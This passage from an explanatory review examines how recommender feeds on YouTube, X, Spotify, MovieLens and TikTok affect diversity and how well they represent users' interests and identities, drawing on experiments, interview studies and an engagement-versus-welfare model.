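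The table also shows a large drop in news, separate from any difference between left and right. News organisations supplied more than a quarter of the posts in people's chronological feeds, which contain only accounts they follow, but about a ninth of the posts in their algorithmic feeds. Judged by the accounts people had chosen to follow, the algorithm under-represented their interest in news. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral measure of interest, because an outlet that posts 50 times a day takes up far more of it than a friend who posts once.

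The experiment also shows that the algorithm's influence can be hard to separate from the user's. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds these people would now see was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who examined those feeds later would attribute the extra posts to the user's own choices. Similarly, if someone follows 40 football accounts because a recommender suggested them, a researcher could mistake this for a natural preference.

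Only a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may react differently from other people. The political direction of the effect is also specific to X in 2023.

### Films, songs and podcasts

The best-known test of whether interests narrow over time is *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), which used records from the film site MovieLens. The data covered 17 years, according to Communications of the ACM. In a summary, lead author Nguyen (2014) explains that the researchers discarded each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in a block were. They then compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

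Nguyen found that as people rated more films on MovieLens, the range of films recommended to them narrowed, and so did the range they rated. The range they rated narrowed less among people who took recommendations than among those who didn't. Nguyen concludes that people's tastes narrow naturally and that a recommender can slow this. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* cites the study in support of Pariser, as evidence that recommenders reduce diversity over time, but leaves out the comparison between the two groups.

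People in that comparison chose for themselves whether to take recommendations, so it isn't an experiment, and more adventurous people may have been more willing to take them. A simulation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, does at least show that the pattern is plausible. Simulated users' choices narrowed even without recommendations, while recommendations made each user's choices more varied and more similar to other users' choices.

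*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. The researchers placed songs in an embedding, where songs that often share a playlist sit close together, and measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. They compared music that people had found themselves with music from sources such as personalised playlists, radio stations and charts. For the vast majority, the music they had found themselves was more varied. People whose listening broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 had also moved away from recommendations.

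Narrower listening through recommendations may reflect how people use the service. Someone who starts a radio station from a favourite song wants more of the same, and might use search to explore. Anderson and colleagues say that they can't tell whether recommendations cause narrower listening. In their experiment, choosing songs by predicted relevance mattered much more for listeners with narrow tastes than for those with broad ones. A recommender that selects songs only by relevance may therefore be less useful to people with broad tastes.

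An experiment with podcasts comes closer to isolating the effect of personalisation. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, a shelf on the home page offered each of them ten podcasts. One group got suggestions based on their music listening, and the other got the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

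The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which adds up −s × ln(s) over all categories, where s is a category's share of a person's listening. Entropy is zero if all listening is in one category, 0.69 if it is split equally between two, and 1.39 if it is split equally between four. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. But 36% more people played a podcast with personalisation. When the researchers included everyone and counted those who played nothing as zero, average entropy was 21% higher with personalisation. Whether personalisation narrowed or broadened listening in this trial therefore depends on who is included in the average.

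The 11.5% figure compares two groups of listeners who may have differed, since personalisation led more people to listen. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast either way, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. So personalisation probably narrowed these people's listening, at least compared with a list of popular podcasts. The effect shrank quickly once the trial ended.

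Personalisation also made listeners about 6% more different from one another. A history enthusiast and a comedy fan who both get the same list of hits may each sample several categories, so their listening will look alike. With suggestions that suit them, both may listen more narrowly, but their feeds will represent them better. The experiment included no questions about listeners' interests, so it can't confirm this explanation.

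Other field experiments have also produced conflicting results. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals consumed, even in parts of a website that weren't personalised. In another, it left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced the variety of what all users consumed combined.

### What happens on short-video apps?

Short-video apps learn from hundreds of reactions a day, which could make their feeds narrow faster. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) finds that TikTok users often spend a session in a "micro-bubble" of videos from only a few clusters of topics. The clusters change over time, though, so the same people see a much broader range in the long run. A researcher who recorded only one evening would therefore find a bubble that might not appear in several months of recordings. Over time, TikTok also recommended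 less popular videos, while people spent more time on the app. This is consistent with a system that gradually moves from general hits to individual tastes, but it doesn't show whether the system serves all of a person's tastes.

Researchers who start with new accounts usually find narrowing. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users on the Chinese video site Bilibili saw a less varied range of categories the longer they used it. In Baumann and colleagues' TikTok audit, accounts that got more videos matching their interests saw fewer new hashtags. But a new account's first feed is varied because the system knows nothing about the user, so some narrowing is an inherent part of personalisation. It becomes a problem for representation if the feed narrows to one of the user's interests and leaves out the others.

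*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed real users for seven days and compared how many of the available categories each person had interacted with against the median for all users. The share of people in a "filter bubble" by this measure stayed roughly stable among those who watched at least three videos a day, but rose steadily among those who watched fewer. Much of that rise could be because someone who watches two videos a day can't interact with many categories in a week, however varied the feed is.

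### Why do the results conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing personalised feeds with different alternatives. Personalised podcasts narrowed listening compared with a list of hits. On YouTube, following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than people's own choices did, and on X the algorithm gave Democrats more conservative posts than the accounts they followed did. These results don't contradict each other, because what people would see without personalisation differs in each case. *Follow the guides* (2021) compares a music streaming service with another alternative, French radio, and finds that radio stations usually repeat songs more than the service's users do, but often play more songs by less popular artists. The service's algorithmic and editorial recommendations could also push listeners in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

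The length of the studies is another reason. People spent an average of 23 minutes on the copy of YouTube, the podcast trial ran for two weeks, and the experiment on X ran for about seven weeks. These experiments could miss slow changes. The studies of films on MovieLens and music on Spotify covered much longer periods, but they can't establish what caused the changes they found because people had chosen how much to rely on recommendations. Even a long experiment would have trouble isolating the effect of recommendations because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, people in the control group still see what friends in the other group have discovered and shared.

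The categories are often too coarse to show the loss of an interest. Spotify had 13 podcast categories at the time of the trial, including "Lifestyle & Health" and "Sports & Recreation". If a listener's beekeeping podcasts were replaced by yoga podcasts, and both were filed under "Lifestyle & Health", the entropy wouldn't change. The categories in the political experiments are even coarser, because a video about bees has no political leaning.

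Averages can also hide users whose feeds become less varied. Suppose all users start with equally varied feeds, and a new algorithm makes 95% of the feeds 10% more varied and the rest 50% less varied. The average still rises by 7%. None of the main results above includes the number of users whose feeds stopped covering one of their interests.

### A more varied feed can still lose an interest

An increase in diversity, even if measured perfectly, doesn't mean that feeds represent people better. Suppose a platform has five users, each with a feed of 20 items. Four are football fans with a slight interest in cookery. The fifth also follows football but likes poetry and beekeeping too, and her feed matches her history exactly. If the platform then adds more cookery and travel to everyone's feed to increase variety, her feed will match her history less closely.

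| | Feed before | Feed after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four fans | 18 football, 2 cookery | 12 football, 4 cookery, 4 travel | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| The football follower | 14 football, 5 poetry, 1 beekeeping | 10 football, 4 poetry, 3 cookery, 3 travel | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| Average of all five | | | 0.41 | 1.01 |

Average diversity more than doubles. The football follower's feed also becomes more varied, with four subjects instead of three, but it no longer includes beekeeping. Measuring each user's diversity separately wouldn't reveal this loss either. If the platform later reversed the change, average diversity would fall by about 60%, which could look like evidence of a filter bubble even though her feed would match her history again.

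Diversity scores measure how many different things are in a feed and how evenly they are spread. They don't measure representation, which depends on whether the feed reflects the user's own identity and interests, because that requires a reference point for each user. If a feed leaves out a user's interest in bees, adding cookery and travel might still be welcome, since people can discover new interests that way, but it doesn't make up for the omission.

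### What do weak political bubbles mean for smaller interests?

The evidence that personalisation traps most people among like-minded political views is weak, at least on the large platforms that researchers have tested. This doesn't mean that recommenders also represent people's minor interests well. A system that favours popular content will keep showing people the opposing side in American politics, which has millions of enthusiastic viewers, but favouring popular content doesn't help a niche interest such as beekeeping.

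A recommender that pulls feeds towards the average could weaken political bubbles and also shrink minor interests. Suppose it sets each person's feed halfway between their own viewing and the average. If 90% of a man's political viewing is right-wing and the average is 50%, his political feed will be 70% right-wing, and researchers will report a moderating effect. If 10% of a woman's viewing is about beekeeping and the average is 0.2%, beekeeping will make up about 5% of her feed, roughly half its share of her viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' results are compatible with a pull towards the average, but they measured only political slant, so their experiment can't show whether YouTube does this to hobbies.

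Quick forgetting also has both a benefit and a drawback. YouTube's sidebar stops recommending far-right videos within about 30 videos, which helps someone who wants to move away from them. But a run of 30 videos can easily include none about bees by chance, as can the 40 actions that Snapchat's model reads. A system that forgot hobbies as quickly could repeatedly stop recommending beekeeping videos to someone who was still interested. The risk may be smaller in practice, because the far-right accounts had switched their whole news diet, which is a much clearer signal than a short gap between videos about bees, and because YouTube's homepage forgot more slowly than its sidebar.

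The small effects on political attitudes are even weaker evidence about minor interests. Someone can lose poetry from her feed without changing her mind about anything, and a survey about gun control or the minimum wage wouldn't detect the loss. These studies also don't show that minor interests usually disappear. Spotify's podcast trial gives some reason for optimism, because personalised suggestions made listeners less alike than lists of hits did. But the trial shows only that listening differed more from person to person. A listener interested in both beekeeping and comedy could hear only comedy and still differ from everyone else in the trial.

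## What do people say when a feed shows only part of them?

Records of what someone played can show that she stopped hearing about bees, but not whether she noticed or minded. Some researchers have therefore asked people how well their feeds reflect them. Most of these studies are interviews with small groups of TikTok users about the app's main feed, the For You page. Interviewees often offer a folk theory, an everyday explanation of how a system works, based on experience rather than technical knowledge. Even a wrong folk theory can affect a feed, because people act on it and the system records what they do.

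### Everything from the corners of my mind

Many people think TikTok represents them very well. In *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 students from three colleges and universities in California in early 2021. Their average age was 23, and 11 identified as Hispanic or Latino. Most saw themselves as having many interests that change over time, and they judged a feed by whether it kept up with them. One woman said TikTok showed her "everything from the corners of my mind". Another, who liked pets, theatre, education and horse videos, was pleased to get them all in one place.

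One TikTok user didn't expect every interest to appear every day. She liked frog videos, and when she hadn't seen any for a while, she was confident they would return. TikTok feeds do cover more topics over several months than in a single session. Her confidence suggests that some users don't count a temporary gap as a loss.

Lee and colleagues compare the feed to a crystal. Users see many sides of themselves reflected in it and expect the reflections to change as they themselves change. *Not Just 'For You'* (Cullen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to communication and identity work on TikTok. Identity work is the effort people put into forming and affirming a sense of who they are.

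The students also recognised parts of themselves in strangers. One Mexican woman who had found Spanish hard to learn enjoyed videos by "no sabo kids", a nickname for Latinos who don't speak the language well. She liked seeing how many people loved being Mexican without knowing Spanish. But the students usually had a simpler picture of the people in the videos than of themselves, and one described creators as vessels for content. A feed can therefore reflect many parts of a viewer's identity even if each creator shows only one part of their own life.

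These interviews show that people can feel well represented, but their feeds may still have been incomplete. People notice a frog video more easily than they notice that videos about another interest are missing, so feeling understood is better evidence that the interests in a profile are correct (precision) than that the profile includes all of a person's interests (recall). The researchers also recruited only active TikTok users, which left out anyone who had quit because the app didn't suit them.

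### What do people think TikTok filters out?

For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. Participants believed that the algorithm actively suppressed content related to some social groups, based on race, body size, disability, class, sexuality or politics. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory. They say that people who benefit from the system have "algorithmic privilege", and that people whose groups it makes invisible suffer "algorithmic representational harm".

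Participants changed how they used TikTok to resist this suppression and bring their feeds closer to how they saw themselves. A white woman in the Californian study similarly began liking more videos by Black creators after noticing that she was seeing mostly white creators. If her feed then became more varied, she might conclude that she had overcome a bias, but an algorithm that simply responds to likes would have produced the same change.

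Simpson and Semaan (2021), in *For You, or For"You"?*, interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that TikTok affirmed their LGBTQ+ identity while also violating their identities as individuals. For example, a bisexual man's feed might be full of videos by gay men, some of whom joke that bisexual people can't make up their minds. He would get plenty of LGBTQ+ content and still feel that it isn't for him. Simpson and Semaan call their concept "algorithmic exclusion". The part of their definition quoted in course notes titled *TikTok* concerns algorithms that build and rebuild structures of exclusion, on one platform or more widely.

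*Taming TikTok* (Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, reports a similar mixture from interviews with ten Black, Latino and Asian users aged 19 to 27. The content they encountered most often represented people of colour, but they also reported discriminatory videos and suppression. Someone can see many videos by members of her own group and still suspect that she would see more without interference, because a feed doesn't show what the platform held back.

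### Merged into a larger group

A feed can also reflect a group but not the differences within it. In *We're not all construction workers*, Lutz and Aragon (2024) surveyed 59 TikTok users of Latin American descent in the United States and interviewed 19 people, in English or Spanish. They recruited partly through personal networks, and 39 of the survey respondents had Mexican roots.

Of the 59 respondents, 86% said that TikTok's For You page made them happy, but 10%, or about six people, did not feel represented at all. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The sample was also skewed towards people with better feeds, because participants had to be seeing some Latino content on TikTok already.

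Language was a common source of mismatch. Of the respondents, 91.5% received videos in Spanish, although 22% weren't fluent or fully comfortable in it and another 7% had roots in Brazil, Aruba or Jamaica and no Hispanic heritage. Only two of the 19 interviewees remembered TikTok asking whether they knew Spanish. Some people welcomed these videos as a link to their community, while others found them frustrating. The "no sabo" videos that comforted the Mexican student in California also drew criticism in this study. One interviewee of Indigenous descent said that some Indigenous people reject the label because they grew up speaking English and an Indigenous language and never spoke Spanish in the first place.

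Interviewees also described Mexicans as the "default Latino" on TikTok and elsewhere. Lutz and Aragon call the general problem "algorithmic identity compression", in which a system simplifies overlapping identities into one larger group and discards cultural details. For example, TikTok might treat a Salvadoran woman as generically Latina and show her mostly Mexican videos. They distinguish this from "identity flattening", Walker and DeVito's (2020) term for when people present a simpler identity because they expect others to accept it more readily. The same woman would be flattening her identity if she stopped mentioning El Salvador in her own videos because she thought viewers preferred a generic Latina.

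The researchers suggest several ways in which TikTok could cause compression. It gives each video a single language label, which poorly fits videos that mix English and Spanish. Creators who want a large audience add the names of many countries as hashtags, so a Cuban dance video might also be tagged with Mexico and Bolivia. Trends also reward creators for repeating popular stereotypes. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers studied what people said and did not test how much each mechanism changes a feed.

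The study's own counts also fit poorly with Lutz and Aragon's claim that participants generally felt TikTok had categorised them only as Latino, except for the Mexicans, who felt it knew they were Mexican. Of the 19 interviewees, 13 thought TikTok had data about their ethnicity, but only seven of those 13 were Mexican, so six of the eight non-Mexican interviewees must have thought so too.

In the study's sorting exercise, interviewees saw 20 faces from TikTok search results, chose 12, and ranked them by how well they represented an identity such as Mexican. They all agreed that any of the faces could belong to the group, but they left out faces they described as Black or Afro-Latino more often than others. This suggests that a feed could under-represent Black Latino creators without any prejudice in the software. If Latino viewers also scroll past these creators more often, a system that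 learns from engagement will recommend them less. The three Afro-Latino interviewees said they had to look for such videos deliberately, so the videos existed but rarely reached their feeds.

Several interviewees objected to stereotypes, including skits that portray Latina women as loud and stupid. They were more divided about videos of Latino men doing manual work. The woman whose words gave the paper its title was proud of her community's manual workers and wanted them to stay visible, but she also wanted people to see how many Latinos were earning degrees. Her complaint was about the proportion of videos showing each, which a count of stereotyped videos would not measure.

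### Creators who feel confined to one role

People who post on TikTok can also feel reduced to one trait. For *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary creators, who felt that TikTok confined them to narrow images of Black people. The researchers call these images "algorithmic monoliths". One creator said that social media likes to "put us all in one box". Another, a graduate student, found that TikTok favoured stories of "Black excellence", which can isolate Black people who want to be ordinary.

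Creators' appearance seemed to affect how well their videos did, even when the videos had nothing to do with beauty. A student athlete and a creator who covered current events both noticed more engagement when they had styled hair and false eyelashes. The software may favour this look, or viewers may prefer it and the software may amplify their preference. Creators can't tell which, because they see only the engagement figures, which would rise in both cases.

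The researchers chose these ten people from 30 applicants and turned away those who had not experienced shadowbanning or were new to making videos. The interviews can therefore show what suppression feels like to those who report it, but not how many Black creators experience it or how well TikTok represents these women as viewers.

Creators' beliefs can affect what viewers see. One graduate student was reluctant to post about her love of coffee and yoga because she associated coffee with white men in Brooklyn and thought yoga videos had to look a certain way. Some creators used hashtags such as #BlackGirlTikTok to find a Black audience, while others avoided them because they feared restrictions or wanted to reach more people. If many creators avoided such tags, TikTok would have less information to match their videos with interested viewers. The belief that TikTok hides Black creators could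 therefore make them harder to find, even if the belief were false.

### Stuck on one interest

Other people complain that a feed shows too much of one trait. One of the Californian students had been a keen Disney fan at 16, and Instagram's Explore page was still full of Disney no matter what else she liked. She therefore used the page less and less, which gave Instagram less data showing that her interests had changed.

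Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023. They use the term "algorithmic persistence" to describe users' experience of continuing to get unwanted content despite trying to remove it. After a friend borrowed one participant's phone and searched for a health problem, videos about antibiotics kept appearing on the participant's feed. Another participant said a single search could shape the feed for five weeks.

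Unwanted content can also come from an assumption about a group. One man was annoyed by sexually suggestive videos that he had never searched for, and thought TikTok showed them to him because he was male. Sometimes the feed suggests an identity that the person doesn't recognise at all. According to Real Life's *Mirror of Your Mind*, people on Twitter wondered why their TikTok feeds implied that they were bisexual, for example, or had two children.

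Unwanted videos may persist partly because of how people try to get rid of them. Nine of the 14 participants scrolled quickly past these videos, but only two used the "Not interested" button, which usually worked better than skipping in Kaplan and colleagues' tests. Vera and Ghosh recruited people by asking what kinds of content they were trying to avoid, so their sample was bound to include frustrated users, just as the Californian study's sample was likely to include contented ones.

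When a feed shows too much of one interest, it often shows too little of another. If 80 of a student's next 100 posts are about Disney, only 20 are left for her other interests. She will notice the Disney posts first, and may never mention the missing posts in an interview.

### Putting the feeling on a scale

A survey with a good measure of these feelings can show how common they are, which interviews with a dozen people can't. Taylor and Choi (2022) adapted such a measure from research on close relationships, in which psychologists ask whether people feel that a partner understands and supports them. Parfaite's doctoral thesis, *‘Filtered Out’ but Not Forgotten* (2024), describes the two resulting scales and applies them to TikTok. The responsiveness scale includes statements such as "The FYP algorithm really gets who I am" (FYP stands for the For You page), and the insensitivity scale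 includes "The FYP algorithm ignores who I am". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

Two scales let users report mixed feelings. A poet might feel that her TikTok feed matches her sense of humour but leaves out her poetry, and she could score highly on both scales. But the statements are about the feed as a whole, so her scores wouldn't show that poetry was the problem. They also can't show an omission she hasn't noticed.

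Parfaite surveyed 445 Black TikTok users in the United States, with a median age of 37, through the recruitment service Prolific. She measured racial identity centrality (how important being Black is to a person's idea of who they are) and how much people knew about TikTok's algorithm. The table shows the difference in score associated with a one standard deviation increase in each trait, after adjusting for the others.

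| | Responsiveness score | Insensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity centrality | +1.09 | +1.09 |
| Awareness that one's own behaviour shapes the feed | +1.92 | +1.89 |
| Awareness of ethical problems, such as prejudice | −1.36 | −1.84 |
| Average score of all respondents | 22.81 | 24.40 |

Parfaite concludes that people for whom being Black is more central to their identity see the feed as both more responsive and more insensitive. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Judging from the published standard errors, a difference of 1.09 points is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

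The second half of that conclusion is in serious doubt because the insensitivity scale may be reversed. The thesis's appendix marks the scale "(R)", for reverse coding, which turns a 1 into a 5 and a 5 into a 1. If Parfaite analysed the reversed scores, a high score would mean a person did *not* feel ignored.

Several of the results make more sense if the insensitivity scores were reversed, so that a high score means the algorithm seemed considerate. People who were more aware that recommendations can carry prejudice had lower insensitivity scores, which would be odd if low scores meant that the algorithm seemed considerate. The average of 24.40 over seven statements is about 3.5 out of 5, which would mean that people agreed fairly strongly that TikTok ignored them. If the scores were reversed, their average agreement was only 2.5. Parfaite also adds the two scales together to measure "total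 responsiveness", which works only if high scores on both are favourable. Finally, she found that people who were more aware of how the feed works had higher insensitivity scores, whereas Taylor and Choi had found a weak link in the opposite direction. Reversing her scores would remove that disagreement.

Checking whether the scores are reversed would require the individual answers. If the scores are reversed, the survey shows that people with a more central Black identity felt both better understood and less ignored, which is nearly the opposite of ambivalence. The survey can't explain the result in either case. These users might put more effort into training their feeds, or a strong interest in Black culture might be easy for TikTok to detect. Together, all the traits Parfaite measured explained only about 13% of the variation in total responsiveness.

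The thesis also has evidence of mixed feelings that doesn't depend on the scales. In an analysis of TikTok videos and comments, Parfaite found Black users who enjoyed the feed but also thought it was biased, a tension she calls "algorithmic dissonance". Some worked within the system to make their videos more visible, some made videos criticising it, and others ran their own tests for racial bias. Such tests are hard to interpret because a difference between two users' feeds could easily be due to chance. In Baumann and colleagues' audit, two artificial accounts with the same two interests ended up with opposite feeds.

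### The moderation documents

At least one suspicion of suppression had a basis in TikTok's own rules. In 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that moderators deliberately suppressed content featuring people from marginalised groups, including disabled people. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) summarise this reporting in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* and add that a further investigation in 2020 found the practice seemed to have continued despite the criticism. TikTok capped the number of views that some potential victims of bullying could get, rather than restricting the bullies, and presented this as a way to prevent bullying, according to ASU News' *Professor* (2022), an interview about panel discussions with TikTok users.

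A cap like this operates outside the user model. Suppose 50,000 people would enjoy a disabled comedian's clips, and TikTok stops showing each clip after 5,000 views. At least 90% of those people will miss any given clip, even if their user models record the interest perfectly. To a viewer, this feels the same as if the system had missed her interest or few such clips existed. Searching for disabled comedians and finding plenty of clips would rule out a shortage, but she still couldn't tell whether moderators had limited the clips or the system had misjudged her.

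Suppression can also start with other users. One creator whom Williams and colleagues interviewed made family-friendly videos in costume, and said that white women kept reporting them for nudity. Another said that TikTok had flagged her Caribbean dancing as inappropriate although she was fully dressed. Both complaints are plausible, since Ungless and colleagues note that journalists have found biases in both automatic and human moderation. But a creator who sees her audience shrink usually can't tell whether a moderator, a classifier or hostile viewers were responsible, or whether people liked the video less.

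The documents support the Identity Strainer Theory most directly for disability, one of the traits Karizat and colleagues' participants named. They don't show that TikTok suppressed every group on the participants' list, or that it still had such rules when later researchers did their interviews. Participants may also have heard about the documents. Simpson and Semaan mention recent press reports that TikTok was suppressing LGBTQ+ users, and someone who has read one may blame suppression for a gap that has another cause. If 15 people share a suspicion, their accounts therefore can't be counted as 15 independent observations of the algorithm.

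Whether a viewer can fix her feed depends on why it leaves things out. If TikTok has misjudged her interests, she can like more videos by disabled comedians, and on a platform with an editable profile she can add the interest herself. Neither step will bring her a clip that has already reached its cap.

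## Is an under-represented interest a harm, or a correct reading of what the person wants?

If poems disappear from the football follower's feed, the recommender may have misjudged her, or she may have lost interest in poetry without admitting it to herself. The feed needs fixing only in the first case. Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their behaviour seems to show they want). Most recommenders rely on revealed preferences, so someone who complains about a missing interest is often contradicting her own past behaviour.

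### The case for trusting behaviour

It is easier to say you like opera than to spend an evening watching one. Suppose a man lists opera among his interests and has never mentioned dogs. In one month, his feed offers him 20 opera clips and 20 dog-training videos. He skips 18 of the opera clips and watches 15 of the dog videos to the end. If the recommender then drops opera, it has stopped acting on a flattering description he wrote of himself, rather than erased part of him.

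Stated interests also go out of date. Guo and colleagues at Meta explain that an interest Instagram has inferred can expire once the activity behind it fades, but one that a user typed in stays until the user changes it. Someone who said she loved sourdough one winter could still be getting bread videos three years later, whereas a system that relied on her behaviour would have dropped them once she stopped engaging with them.

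If a woman watches celebrity gossip every night but says she would rather watch documentaries, a company that shows her documentaries is deciding which of her preferences should count. She might be grateful or feel lectured. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, criticise recommenders for learning from behaviour, but concede that there is no definitive way to know someone's "true" preferences.

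### What a record of clicks leaves open

The argument works for the man with the opera clips because he had 20 chances to watch one, and skipping a clip is evidence of his taste. It doesn't work for the football follower once her feed stops showing her poems, because the system then has no new evidence of whether she likes them.

Even a free choice can leave the person's wishes unclear, as with the viewer who stopped on a video for twelve seconds. Brown credits this point to the economist Amartya Sen, who recommended also using other sources of information, such as introspection and discussion.

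People's choices can also contradict each other. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, though they got no reward for it. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Setting a limit is a choice too, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether these people wanted the scrolling or the limit. A defender of revealed preferences could answer that 84% of the screen time remained. The experiment was also about time spent on phones, and someone can want an hour less of TikTok without wanting a different mix of videos.

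Some clicks are attempts to steer the algorithm. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* points out that a fan of niche videos may like and watch more of them than she wants to at the time, so that the algorithm keeps recommending them. In the paper's survey of 100 people, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the general difficulty that a recommender predicts clicks, although its purpose is to identify preferences.

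### When more viewing leaves someone worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A well-meaning host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill it. The paper's mathematical model similarly assumes a platform that is trying to make its users better off but can't observe their welfare, so it maximises the length of their visits instead.

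Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth if the user spent it elsewhere.
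- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which have no value to her and cost her W each. This gives two formulas:

Engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

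Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average, and each one leaves her one unit better off.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Of these, viewed after she has had enough | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, engagement increases from 5 items to 9, while the user's welfare falls from 5 to 1. At 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave her 4 units worse off, so she stops opening the app. The company would see engagement grow steadily and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement reduces the user's welfare to zero.

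A long visit can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 8/9, she again views nine items, but her welfare is 9. The platform can't distinguish this visit from the one with a welfare of 1 by length alone.

A smaller interest can also get lost in this model. When a feed mixes several kinds of content, its p, q and v are the averages of theirs, weighted by each kind's share of the feed. Suppose football clips have a moreishness of 0.8 and poems have 0, and they are otherwise alike. If 30% of the feed is poems, its moreishness is 0.56, so the football follower views about 6.3 items and her welfare is about 3.7. Without poems, she views nine items and her welfare is 1. A platform that tests both versions and keeps the one with longer visits will drop the poems and leave her worse off. The model leaves out any taste for variety, though, and by the same arithmetic she would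 be best off with only poems, however much she loves football.

Kleinberg and colleagues also offer defenders of revealed preferences some support, proving that engagement is a fairly good guide to a user's welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, each item's value stays within 0.05 of 2, and a user is best served by visits of five items. If the platform maximises engagement, she loses at most about 0.6 of her roughly 5 units of welfare. These conditions seem more likely to hold on a gardening forum than on a short-video app.

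Platforms could find out how moreish their content is by asking people after a visit whether they were happy with the time they spent. If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, people are probably staying longer than they want to. But the model can't show which side of a person should count, because one of its assumptions is that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones.

### Choices made in a hurry

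If impulses distort behaviour, a recommender trained on hasty choices should reflect people's wishes less well than one trained on careful choices. Agan and colleagues tested this by studying favouritism towards people's own social group. In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from 42. Each film came with a recommendation under a stranger's name, which the researchers assigned at random to suggest a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose, while others had five and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

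A name from the participant's own group raised a film's chance of selection by 1.4 percentage points without time pressure and by 3.1 points with it. The researchers then trained a recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

The effect of haste on people's own choices is uncertain. If the two estimates are about equally precise, chance alone would produce a difference of 1.7 points roughly one time in eight. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, neither condition showed significant favouritism, although the recommenders again differed (3.3 places versus 1.9).

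The researchers also studied Facebook's News Feed. On video calls, 662 American users went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and, for each post by a person rather than a company, rated how much they wanted to see it. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by people of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers also compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India and found a difference of 1.11 places.

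One place in 60 is a small shift, but the researchers also recorded what roughly 100 of the American users had recently reacted to or commented on.

| Set of ten posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| First ten posts in the feed | 50.5% |
| Posts the user had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

On average, users saw fewer posts by people of other races in their feeds than they said they wanted, but more than their reactions would suggest. The feed influenced those reactions, since users can't react to posts they haven't seen.

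Agan and colleagues found no such favouritism in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, and people report thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to engage with. They see this as consistent with their theory, but acknowledge that the two algorithms also differ in other ways. The questions differed too, because they asked users how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was, and familiarity isn't a preference.

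Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 users rated the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, shown in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it.

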